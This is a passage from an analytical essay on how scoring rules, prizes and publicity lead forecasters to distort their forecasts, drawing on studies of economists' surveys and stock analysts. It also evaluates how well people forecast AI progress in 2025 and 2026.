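Forecasting tournaments often use proper scoring rules but give prizes only to the people with the best scores, so forecasters are again competing for rank. In the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament that Tetlock helped lead, the top 2 percent became "superforecasters" and got a paid trip to a conference. A forecaster who wants that title is trying to finish in the top 2 percent, which is not quite the same as trying to get the best expected score.

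Some contestants submit forecasts that improve their chance of placing well, even if those forecasts differ from their beliefs. Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, later said he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then chose the forecasts with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

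*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulates how much a contestant could gain by distorting forecasts. A perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions about quantities, with prizes for the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.5 percent of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2 percent after distorting one, and 17.3 percent after distorting two. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once there were about ten questions, so long tournaments reduce the incentive to distort as well as the role of luck.

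Scoring rules can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs when nobody is competing. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's penalty over the time a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen imagine an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks. If it happens, the question closes and the average covers only those two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and those two weeks hardly count, so a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by initially reporting a probability above 10 percent.

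An early forecast therefore counts 26 times as much if the event happens. This is the same fault as giving extra weight to disaster years. By the earlier formula, with a weight of 26, someone who believes the probability is 10 percent would get the best expected score by reporting 74 percent.

Sempere and Lawsen found a question on the site where the early forecasts looked too high, but they doubted that anyone had done this on purpose. People can learn habits that score well without knowing why they work. Likewise, forecasters who exaggerate in the way one of the other models predicts may be doing so deliberately, or they may believe their numbers and have become prominent because exaggeration happened to be rewarded.

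### Paying with lottery tickets

Organizers could avoid the problem by paying every forecaster according to their score. But one big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to hand out. Witkowski and colleagues therefore looked for a way to award a single prize without discouraging honest forecasts.

No contest in which the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has a limited number of possible winners, while a forecaster can state any probability between 0 and 100 percent, so some changes to a forecast make no difference to who wins.

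Their solution is a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. It builds on a payment scheme from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, that compares each person's score with the average of everyone else's. With *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{\text{others}}\right),$$

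where *R* is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Everyone starts with an equal chance and gains or loses tickets according to their relative score. Forecasters can't affect their rivals' scores, so the only way to get more tickets is to improve their own expected score, and the way to do that is to be honest.

Under this system, Carla estimates that she has a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she honestly says 80 percent and a 49.9 percent chance if she says 91 percent. In the ordinary contest, the same exaggeration raised her chance from 20 to 80 percent.

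The disadvantage of the lottery is that even the best forecaster is unlikely to win. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 100 would win at most 2 percent of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

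Identifying the better forecaster by score can take a long time. If one contestant's average Brier score is 0.05 better than another's, the better contestant would win only about 69 percent of the time after 100 questions. Adding questions doesn't help if their outcomes all depend on a single election.

Tournament organizers can use lotteries to reward honest forecasts, but the press doesn't hand out attention this way. A forecaster who wants to be known for predicting the crash is still in a winner-take-all contest.

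### Where distortion should be largest

Researchers can test these models without knowing what forecasters believe, because the models imply that people with different incentives will publish different forecasts. If Laster and colleagues are right, independent consultants should depart furthest from the consensus because they have the most to gain from publicity, and economists at industrial companies should stay closest to it because they mostly advise their own managers. Laster's team found this pattern in twenty years of growth forecasts, though part of the explanation may be that people who enjoy disagreeing are more likely to become independent consultants.

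Attaching names to forecasts should also affect how bold they are, but the direction depends on the forecaster's motive. Forecasters who want credit for being right should be bolder under their own names, while those who fear looking foolish should be bolder when anonymous. The economist Dean Croushore gave the fear of looking foolish as a reason for keeping the names in the Survey of Professional Forecasters secret. Comparing named and anonymous forecasts could show which motive is stronger. According to Marinovic and colleagues, however, forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication, which would hide any difference.

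Forecasters with secure reputations should also be bolder, because they can survive a strange forecast that misses and still hope to win the next contest, whereas a young economist may be written off. But older forecasters might be bolder for other reasons, such as having more confidence in their own ability. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's model has the opposite result. In it, managers know how good their information is and make a series of decisions about the same situation. Young managers exaggerate to look talented, while older ones are reluctant to change course because that would suggest their earlier decisions were wrong.

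## Whether named forecasters publish more extreme numbers than anonymous ones

Some surveys of economists print each forecaster's name and others keep it secret, so researchers can compare them to see whether publicity makes forecasts bolder or more cautious. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, quote Dean Croushore's report that some economists expect anonymous forecasts to be less accurate because nobody can hold the forecasters to account.

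### Independent consultants and company economists

Laster and colleagues tested their publicity model on the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators, which names its forecasters. They collected 1,197 forecasts that 129 firms made in the Decembers of 1976 to 1995 for U.S. economic growth in the following year. They sorted the firms by type with the help of the newsletter's editor, then measured how far each forecast was from the consensus, in either direction.

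| Type of firm | Average distance from the consensus (percentage points of growth) |
|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Econometric modeling firms | 0.43 |
| Other organizations | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

Laster's team had expected roughly this order, based on how much each kind of firm gains from publicity. Independent forecasters as a group were no more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest, so their unusual forecasts must have fallen on both sides of the consensus.

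Departing from the consensus reduced accuracy. The consensus had a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, 22 percent smaller than the average forecaster's. Over the whole period, only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the consensus. Independent forecasters had the largest errors. Four firms beat the consensus in the first ten years and ten beat it in the next nine, but no firm beat it in both periods. If all the firms had been equally skilled, about one would have done so by luck.

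Forecasters might also depart from the consensus because they think they know better. In a study of interest rate forecasts discussed by Laster and colleagues, Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann favored this explanation. When a forecaster went 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) above the previous month's consensus, the error rose by 5.6 to 7.9 basis points, so more than half of the departure was a mistake. But overconfidence doesn't explain why independent forecasters depart from the consensus twice as far as company economists, unless overconfident people are more likely to work independently.

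### Do forecasters become bolder with experience?

Following the same people over time can help separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it. Owen Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, did this with the forecasts that Business Week prints under economists' names at the end of each year. His sample ran from 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 econometric models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). In outline, his regression was

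$$\text{distance from consensus} = a + b\,(\text{years in the survey}) + c\,(\text{owns firm}) + \text{error}.$$

Lamont found that economists' forecasts became more extreme and less accurate as they gained experience. For every ten years of experience, their forecasts of economic growth were another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, which is the average of everyone else's forecasts. That is a lot for a number that is often only 2 or 3 percent.

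Experience itself may explain little of this. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while the 11 who founded firms under their own names during the period became much bolder. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) reports that the decline in accuracy disappeared once Lamont controlled for self-employment. The founders are better evidence for the publicity explanation than the Blue Chip comparison, because the same people became bolder when their incentives changed. But there were only 11 of them, and some may have left their employers because they already disagreed with conventional opinion.

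Tom Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's anonymous survey, and his results contradicted Lamont's. The contrast could mean that established economists become bolder only if readers can see their names, but Stark thought that a methodological difference between the surveys could account for both results.

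The surveys differ in several ways besides anonymity. Business Week asks once a year about the year ahead, while the Philadelphia survey asks every quarter about the current quarter and the next four. The Philadelphia survey also tends to keep forecasters whose long-term accuracy is satisfactory, which could remove some persistently extreme forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen plotted growth forecasts from both surveys for 1972 to 1993 and saw wide disagreement throughout in the anonymous Philadelphia survey. They took this as a hint that forecasters herd less when they are anonymous, but said it needed more careful study. The natural experiment seems to show nearly the opposite.

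A second named survey makes anonymity an even less likely explanation. The Wall Street Journal prints economists' names and employers beside their forecasts, and Mitchell and Pearce studied its forecasts of interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate from the 1980s to 2002. After ten years in the survey, an economist's interest rate forecast was slightly closer to the average than a newcomer's, by about 4 basis points. Economists who owned firms named after themselves were again more extreme than the others, this time by 13 to 22 basis points.

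| Survey | Named? | Does the forecaster's employer matter? | Do forecasters become more extreme with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip (Laster and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, independents are most extreme | Not tested |
| Business Week (Lamont) | Yes | Yes, owners are more extreme | Yes, mainly those who founded firms |
| Wall Street Journal (Mitchell and Pearce) | Yes | Yes, owners are more extreme | No, slightly less |
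| Livingston (Pons-Novell) | No | Yes | No |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (Stark) | No | Not reported | Contradicts Lamont |

The Livingston result comes from Pons-Novell's 2003 study of unemployment forecasts, which Mitchell and Pearce summarize. If being named explained the results, forecasters in the Wall Street Journal survey should also become more extreme with time, and employers should matter less in the anonymous Livingston survey. The two named surveys may differ partly because they cover different variables. Laster and colleagues suggested that economists would care more about accuracy when forecasting interest rates and exchange rates, because investors act directly on those numbers.

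Mitchell and Pearce also found that some economists in the Wall Street Journal survey consistently made higher forecasts than others. The Rolodex hypothesis could explain this, since an economist known for optimism has to stay optimistic to keep getting calls, but economists who honestly use different models would also disagree year after year. When Mitchell and Pearce accounted for each economist's own level of boldness, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. Bold people may therefore choose certain jobs, although too few economists may have changed jobs for the survey to show whether changing jobs affects their boldness.

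### Anonymous copies of public forecasts

Economists seem to reuse existing forecasts when they answer anonymous surveys. The European Central Bank asked members of its anonymous panel whether they prepared a new forecast for the survey or sent their latest available one. More than 90 percent said in 2008 that they sent their latest one, and more than 80 percent said so in 2013 (Gemmi and Valchev 2023, *Biased Surveys*). If an economist has already shaded that forecast for clients or the press, the anonymous response will be shaded too.

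Gemmi and Valchev therefore looked for strategic forecasting inside the anonymous Philadelphia survey. Their idea was that a forecaster who wants to stand out will give too little weight to information that everybody has, because rivals are using it too, and too much weight to private information. For the information that everybody has, they used the previous survey's consensus, which forecasters can see before they answer the next one. Their regression was

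$$\text{outcome} - \text{forecast} = \alpha + \beta_1\,(\text{own revision}) + \beta_2\,(\text{last consensus} - \text{own last forecast}) + \text{error}.$$

If forecasters use all their information well, nothing they already know should predict their errors, so β₁ and β₂ should both be zero. For forecasts of economic growth three quarters ahead, β₁ was −0.34 and β₂ was 0.57. Suppose an economist forecast 2 percent last time, when the consensus was 3 percent, and now forecasts 2 percent again. Leaving aside the constant α, growth will average about 2.57 percent, so the economist should have moved more than halfway to that consensus. The negative β₁ means that economists tended to revise their forecasts too far.

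The results were similar for most of the other variables. At this horizon, β₂ was positive for all 15, including inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and β₁ was negative for 13. This rules out the explanation that forecasters overreact to all news, but forecasters who sincerely overrate their own information would make the same errors as those who want to stand out.

To separate these explanations, Gemmi and Valchev ran the same regression on forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff. The staff write these forecasts for internal policy meetings, and the Fed releases them about five years later, so the staff have little publicity to compete for. Gemmi and Valchev mostly found no bias, except in forecasts of government spending.

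This comparison supports the publicity explanation, but less strongly than the paper suggests. The paper's table also has a large and statistically significant β₂ of 1.11 for consumer price inflation. For economic growth, the staff's β₂ was 0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, so the data can't quite rule out a bias as large as the 0.57 in the Philadelphia survey. The contrast is much clearer for industrial production and housing starts, where the staff's β₂ was close to zero and the survey's was almost 0.8. Even there, publicity may not be the only explanation, because the staff work as a team and may correct one another's overconfidence before a forecast is final.

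Gemmi and Valchev give another argument against overconfidence as the explanation. Economists gave too little weight to the latest official figures, and even less to the consensus. Someone who wants to stand out has a particular reason to avoid the consensus, because it shows what rivals are likely to say. But an overconfident economist might do the same if they trusted official statistics more than other economists' opinions. In the journal version, Gemmi and Valchev (2026) add further tests and again conclude that strategic incentives bias the surveys.

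Even an anonymous forecast may therefore not be what the forecaster believes. If named and anonymous surveys give similar numbers, forecasters could be honest in both or exaggerating in both. Anonymity probably encourages honesty more among people who have no public forecast of their own to copy, such as most researchers who answer surveys about AI risk.

### Why young analysts stay close to the consensus

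Stock analysts publish their earnings forecasts under their own names, which seems to discourage young analysts from making bold ones. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. A young analyst who disagrees with the consensus therefore has a reason to publish a forecast closer to it.

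Older analysts depart further from the consensus, according to Hong and colleagues' 1998 working paper. They also tend to publish earlier and revise less often. Some of their apparent boldness may come from this timing, because an analyst who publishes before most rivals has less of a consensus to follow and less information to use.

Economists don't necessarily face the same risk. Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon (2020), in *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?*, followed named economists who forecast American inflation for Bloomberg between 1997 and 2017. The less accurate ones were more likely to disappear from the data, but boldness made no significant difference to whether they disappeared. They were forecasting a figure that was about to come out, and could see one another's forecasts and update their own until shortly before the release. This gave them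 much less room to make a reputation by disagreeing than they would have had when forecasting the year ahead.

The job losses can also skew studies of experience. If bold beginners tend to lose their jobs, the older forecasters who remain should be more cautious on average, even if no individual forecaster changes. Mitchell and Pearce acknowledge that this could explain why economists in the Wall Street Journal survey seemed to become slightly less extreme with experience. It can't explain Lamont's result, which runs in the opposite direction.

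### When bold forecasts contain information

Bold forecasts were less accurate in Lamont's survey, but Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that stock analysts' bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than their herding forecasts. They called a new forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and herding if it moved toward the consensus. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, worked for a large brokerage or had more experience, and less likely if they covered many industries.

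These analysts may have been bold because they knew something. Someone who follows a few companies closely can learn things that rivals have missed, and a new forecast that moves away from everyone else's is a sign of this. Economists forecasting national growth or interest rates mostly read the same official statistics, so they have less private information to justify disagreeing. Mitchell and Pearce compared 33 regular participants in the Wall Street Journal survey with a forecast of no change over the next six months. Eight participants beat that forecast for short-term interest rates, and none did for long-term rates or the exchange rate.

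Bold economic forecasts may still be useful when combined. In *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, Félix, Kräussl and Stork argue that economists have an incentive to stay near the median forecast unless they think they have better information than others. If so, a few unusually high forecasts might signal that the figure will beat expectations. They found that lopsided sets of forecasts helped predict surprises in a wide range of American economic data, though they say only that bold forecasts may have caused the lopsidedness.

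Gemmi and Valchev's estimates suggest that exaggeration makes the consensus more accurate, as some of the contest models predict. They built a model of forecasters who want to stand out and used it to estimate what economists really believed. If everyone had published those beliefs, the consensus forecast for economic growth would have had an average squared error about 47 percent larger.

### How far publicity moves the numbers

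No study here compares what the same person says about the same event with and without their name attached, so estimates of the size of the effect depend on assumptions. Gemmi and Valchev estimate a large effect. In their model, the dispersion of economists' real beliefs about growth was only 44 percent of the dispersion of their published forecasts, and for other variables the figure ranged from 2 to 82 percent. But the model assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, so it attributes all of their excessive disagreement to strategy. If some of them are sincerely overconfident, their real beliefs differ more than the model estimates.

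The Blue Chip data suggest a smaller role for publicity. The type of employer explained only about 10 percent of the variation in forecasts' distance from the consensus. The rest must come from other differences, including honest disagreement, temperament and incentives that vary within each type of firm. Still, if publicity accounts for the whole gap between independent forecasters and company economists, it more than doubles the independents' distance from the consensus.

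Whether being named makes forecasts more or less extreme seems to depend on what the forecaster can gain or lose. Economists who own firms named after themselves have the most to gain from being noticed, and they publish more extreme forecasts in both surveys where researchers could identify them. Young stock analysts can lose their jobs for making extreme forecasts. The effect of experience is less consistent. More experienced forecasters were bolder among stock analysts and in Business Week, but slightly more cautious in the Wall Street Journal.

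## How bold AI forecasts have fared where the answer is known

Forecasts about AI seem at first to break Tetlock's pattern. The boomsters and doomsters he studied did badly because they expected dramatic change and the status quo usually continued. AI changed dramatically in 2025 and 2026, and cautious forecasters often made larger errors than bold ones.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Todd (2026) reviewed the following 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated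 it.

Many of the forecasts come from a panel that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
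| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous open questions) was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7 percent.

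*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made a much bolder forecast and came closer. It described an unusually fast route to AGI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters' own review, estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

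Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18, up to three times as long as promised. The errors on the cautious side were at least as large. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, but they reached 94 percent in about a quarter of the time he expected.

### How far to trust the ranking

Todd has a stake in the result, because critics had said the March 2025 article fell for AI companies' hype. In the new article, Todd concludes that there was too little hype. Todd openly admits to some wrong forecasts, but the clear misses all predicted slower progress than occurred, so admitting them supports the same conclusion.

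The groups' forecasts were also gathered differently. Panel members answered set questions with numbers, while Todd chose and interpreted public statements by company leaders. Todd mostly compared typical forecasts with outcomes instead of calculating Brier scores, so the ranking shows which groups expected too little but not which were overconfident.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline is also a problem, because it makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies might still turn out too optimistic.

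Forecasts on other questions were closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in one survey was a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also acknowledges that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

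Forecasts from earlier periods also had mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 352 AI researchers' forecasts on 32 milestones about six years after they were made, and judged the forecasts "just right". But in a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

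### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that resolved first. These are the average probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

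| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (math problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row were a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

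Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and climate expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

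Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had done worse than similar rules. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones. This doesn't prove that accuracy and worry are unrelated, because being right about hydrogen prices is probably weak evidence of being right about AI risk. A correlation using only the AI questions might be different, but it would be based on very few questions.

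### Why fast change favors bold forecasters

Suppose ten questions ask whether AI will reach a high score on ten different tests, and the answers all depend on the same trend. They are all yes in a fast year and all no in a slow year, and the two are equally likely. An optimist gives each question an 80 percent chance of a yes and a pessimist gives each 20 percent, but neither knows which kind of year is coming.

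In a fast year, the optimist's Brier score is 0.04 and the pessimist's is 0.64. In a slow year, the scores are reversed. Both therefore have an expected score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 percent. After a fast year, the optimist seems to have called ten questions correctly. If the answers were independent, the chance of doing that by luck would be 1 in 1,024. Here the chance is one in two, because all ten answers depend on whether the year is fast or slow.

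Todd's questions are slightly less closely linked than this, but test scores, task lengths and revenue all tend to rise when AI improves faster than expected. Predicting which tests AI would master first would be better evidence of skill. So would correctly answering questions where a general belief in fast progress leads to the wrong answer, as it did for employment in 2025 and 2026.

The cautious forecasters were partly unlucky, but Todd identifies two mistakes that a better forecaster could have avoided. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated test scores as if they rose by equal steps. When a score is low, steady improvement can double it repeatedly, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent may take as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent.

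Expecting more progress than others is also different from being sure about it. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the answer. Carlini found this kind of overconfidence on every question, both in people who expected AGI soon and in those who didn't.

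### Individual records

Bold individuals have done worse than Todd's ranking might suggest. In the table, forecasts from people on both sides count as successes only if the event happens by the stated date.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher (2016) | Deep learning will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | Radiologists remained in demand |
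| Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI (2024) | AI will probably be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | AI will write 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and AI skeptic (2025) | No AI system will do more than four of ten set tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Ed Zitron, writer and AI skeptic (2024) | Meta is "kind of a dying company" | None given | Revenue rose 22 percent in 2025 |

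Whether Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed depends on the test used. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. But Hinton predicted that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and the number of jobs doesn't measure that. Radiologists could still have plenty of work even if a computer read certain scans better than they did.

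Elon Musk keeps postponing his date for superhuman AI. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two claims differ slightly, but the first deadline was 20 months away and the second was 16, so the predicted wait shrank by only four months in more than two years.

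*Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. His forecast is hard to grade because he didn't say whose code would count. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata rejected a simple count of lines, since a short script can generate any number of them, and judged that AI was writing less than 90 percent of the code that large technology companies adopted.

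Marcus was right about the ten tasks, which he had set in late 2024 as a challenge to Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In September 2026, he still put the number solved at "approximately zero", though one of jessicata's readers thought a model from late 2025 could already do the programming task. Marcus did much worse on mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress there in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

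Marcus did better in a larger count, for which the analyst davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT grade 2,218 claims that Marcus published between 2022 and 2026. The models judged more of the claims right than wrong. His specific technical criticisms of AI systems scored highest, but many of these describe flaws that already existed, so they show expertise more than an ability to forecast.

Ed Zitron's record gives reason not to assume that AI skeptics are more careful. Luu examined his predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because he was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen. In a 2024 talk, Zitron said that companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI out of desperation. Both have since grown by at least 15 percent a year. Luu thinks people cite Zitron because he is angry about AI and appears to have checked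 the numbers.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

AI Forecast Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that AI will kill everyone, with a hit for AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16 percent, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it at about 8 percent. At 16 percent, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71, compared with Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better). Yudkowsky was also closer than the superforecasters, but calling his forecast a hit is generous because he may have thought the gold medal was unlikely.

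Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2022 that people deferred too much to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's early expectations that nanotechnology would soon threaten humanity's survival and that a small team could build advanced AI within about a decade. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been very young at the time and had since disowned some of these views. They also said Garfinkel had picked out failures and omitted successes, such as taking AI seriously before most people did.

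The defenders are right that Garfinkel's list is selective, so it can't be used to estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong. It can still show that he has been badly wrong while sounding sure, which matters to anyone tempted to trust his confidence. Early mistakes are also weaker evidence about a forecaster who has since changed methods, though only later forecasts can show whether the new methods are better.

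### Public ledgers of AI predictions

Several websites list AI predictions, and their success rates depend heavily on which predictions they include. AI Forecast Ledger records the "loudest" ones. By August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had come due and one had come true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only failures and open predictions, so its success rate must be zero. It is useful as history, with entries such as Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years, but it can't show how often bold forecasts fail.

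State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 33 successes, 13 partial successes and 23 failures among the annual report's own forecasts. It argues against comparing this record with a coin toss, because most of the forecasts were about specific, unlikely events. Getting half of those right may take more skill than getting 90 percent of easy ones right.

Lenient grading can also raise the share of forecasts counted as correct. AI Prophecy Index (2025) uses AI to help judge 56 predictions by three well-known forecasters. One was that large technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The site counts this as confirmed by adding up the total revenue of three cloud computing businesses, although much of that revenue is unrelated to AI.

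The blogger jessicata found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, the opposite of Todd's result. This is probably because, as jessicata mentions, people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive things. Todd's panels include many people who would never have volunteered a prediction. Progress was faster than the typical panel member expected but slower than many of the boldest public forecasts predicted.

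In a forecast on jessicata's list, Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so McLau's Brier score is 0.36, and anyone who said 1 percent did far better. But OpenAI published its solution to one of the problems about nine months after the deadline, which was about 28 years before the typical researcher in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve one. The skeptics therefore score better on the yes-or-no question about 2025, even though McLau was closer to the actual date.

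### The dispute over futurists

Before the recent progress in AI, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against choosing those famous for getting something big right. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) by having predictions from mid-20th-century science fiction writers scored. He concluded that the writers weren't great at prediction but weren't terrible.

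In *Futurist predictions* (2022), Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and came to a much harsher view, finding both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. Using an existing list prevented Luu from picking the worst cases, but the people on it are there because they are well known, which is the selection Cowen had warned about.

Luu and Karnofsky also disagreed about Ray Kurzweil, who put his own success rate at 86 percent. Volunteers who checked his predictions marked him much lower, and *Assessing Kurzweil* calls him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The argument for "acceptable" is that his predictions weren't yes-or-no guesses, so getting even 30 percent right would be much better than chance. But nobody knows what chance would produce, because there is no agreed base rate for such predictions, so Luu and Karnofsky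 could agree on every grade and still disagree about whether the total was good.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Good forecasts of test scores or revenue give little guidance about catastrophe, because a catastrophe also depends on what powerful AI does and how people respond. Suppose two people each give a 50 percent chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2040. If one thinks such AI would have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 50 percent, their overall estimates of catastrophe are 1 percent and 25 percent.

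Both then see fast progress and conclude that powerful AI is 90 percent likely by 2040. Their estimates rise to 1.8 percent and 45 percent, but the second is still 25 times the first. The evidence about test scores and revenue has not reduced their main disagreement. This may be part of why the tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk.

Inferring AI's effects from its capabilities has already misled forecasters. Computers have become better at reading scans without replacing radiologists, and the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 has not had large effects on employment. Forecasts of serious harm are rarer, and few have reached their deadlines. Brundage said in 2025 that AI capabilities that could cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage would apparently arrive that year. Although jessicata judged this "likely false", Brundage was predicting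 a dangerous capability, which can exist before anyone uses it.

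## How quoted AI catastrophe probabilities compare with surveys

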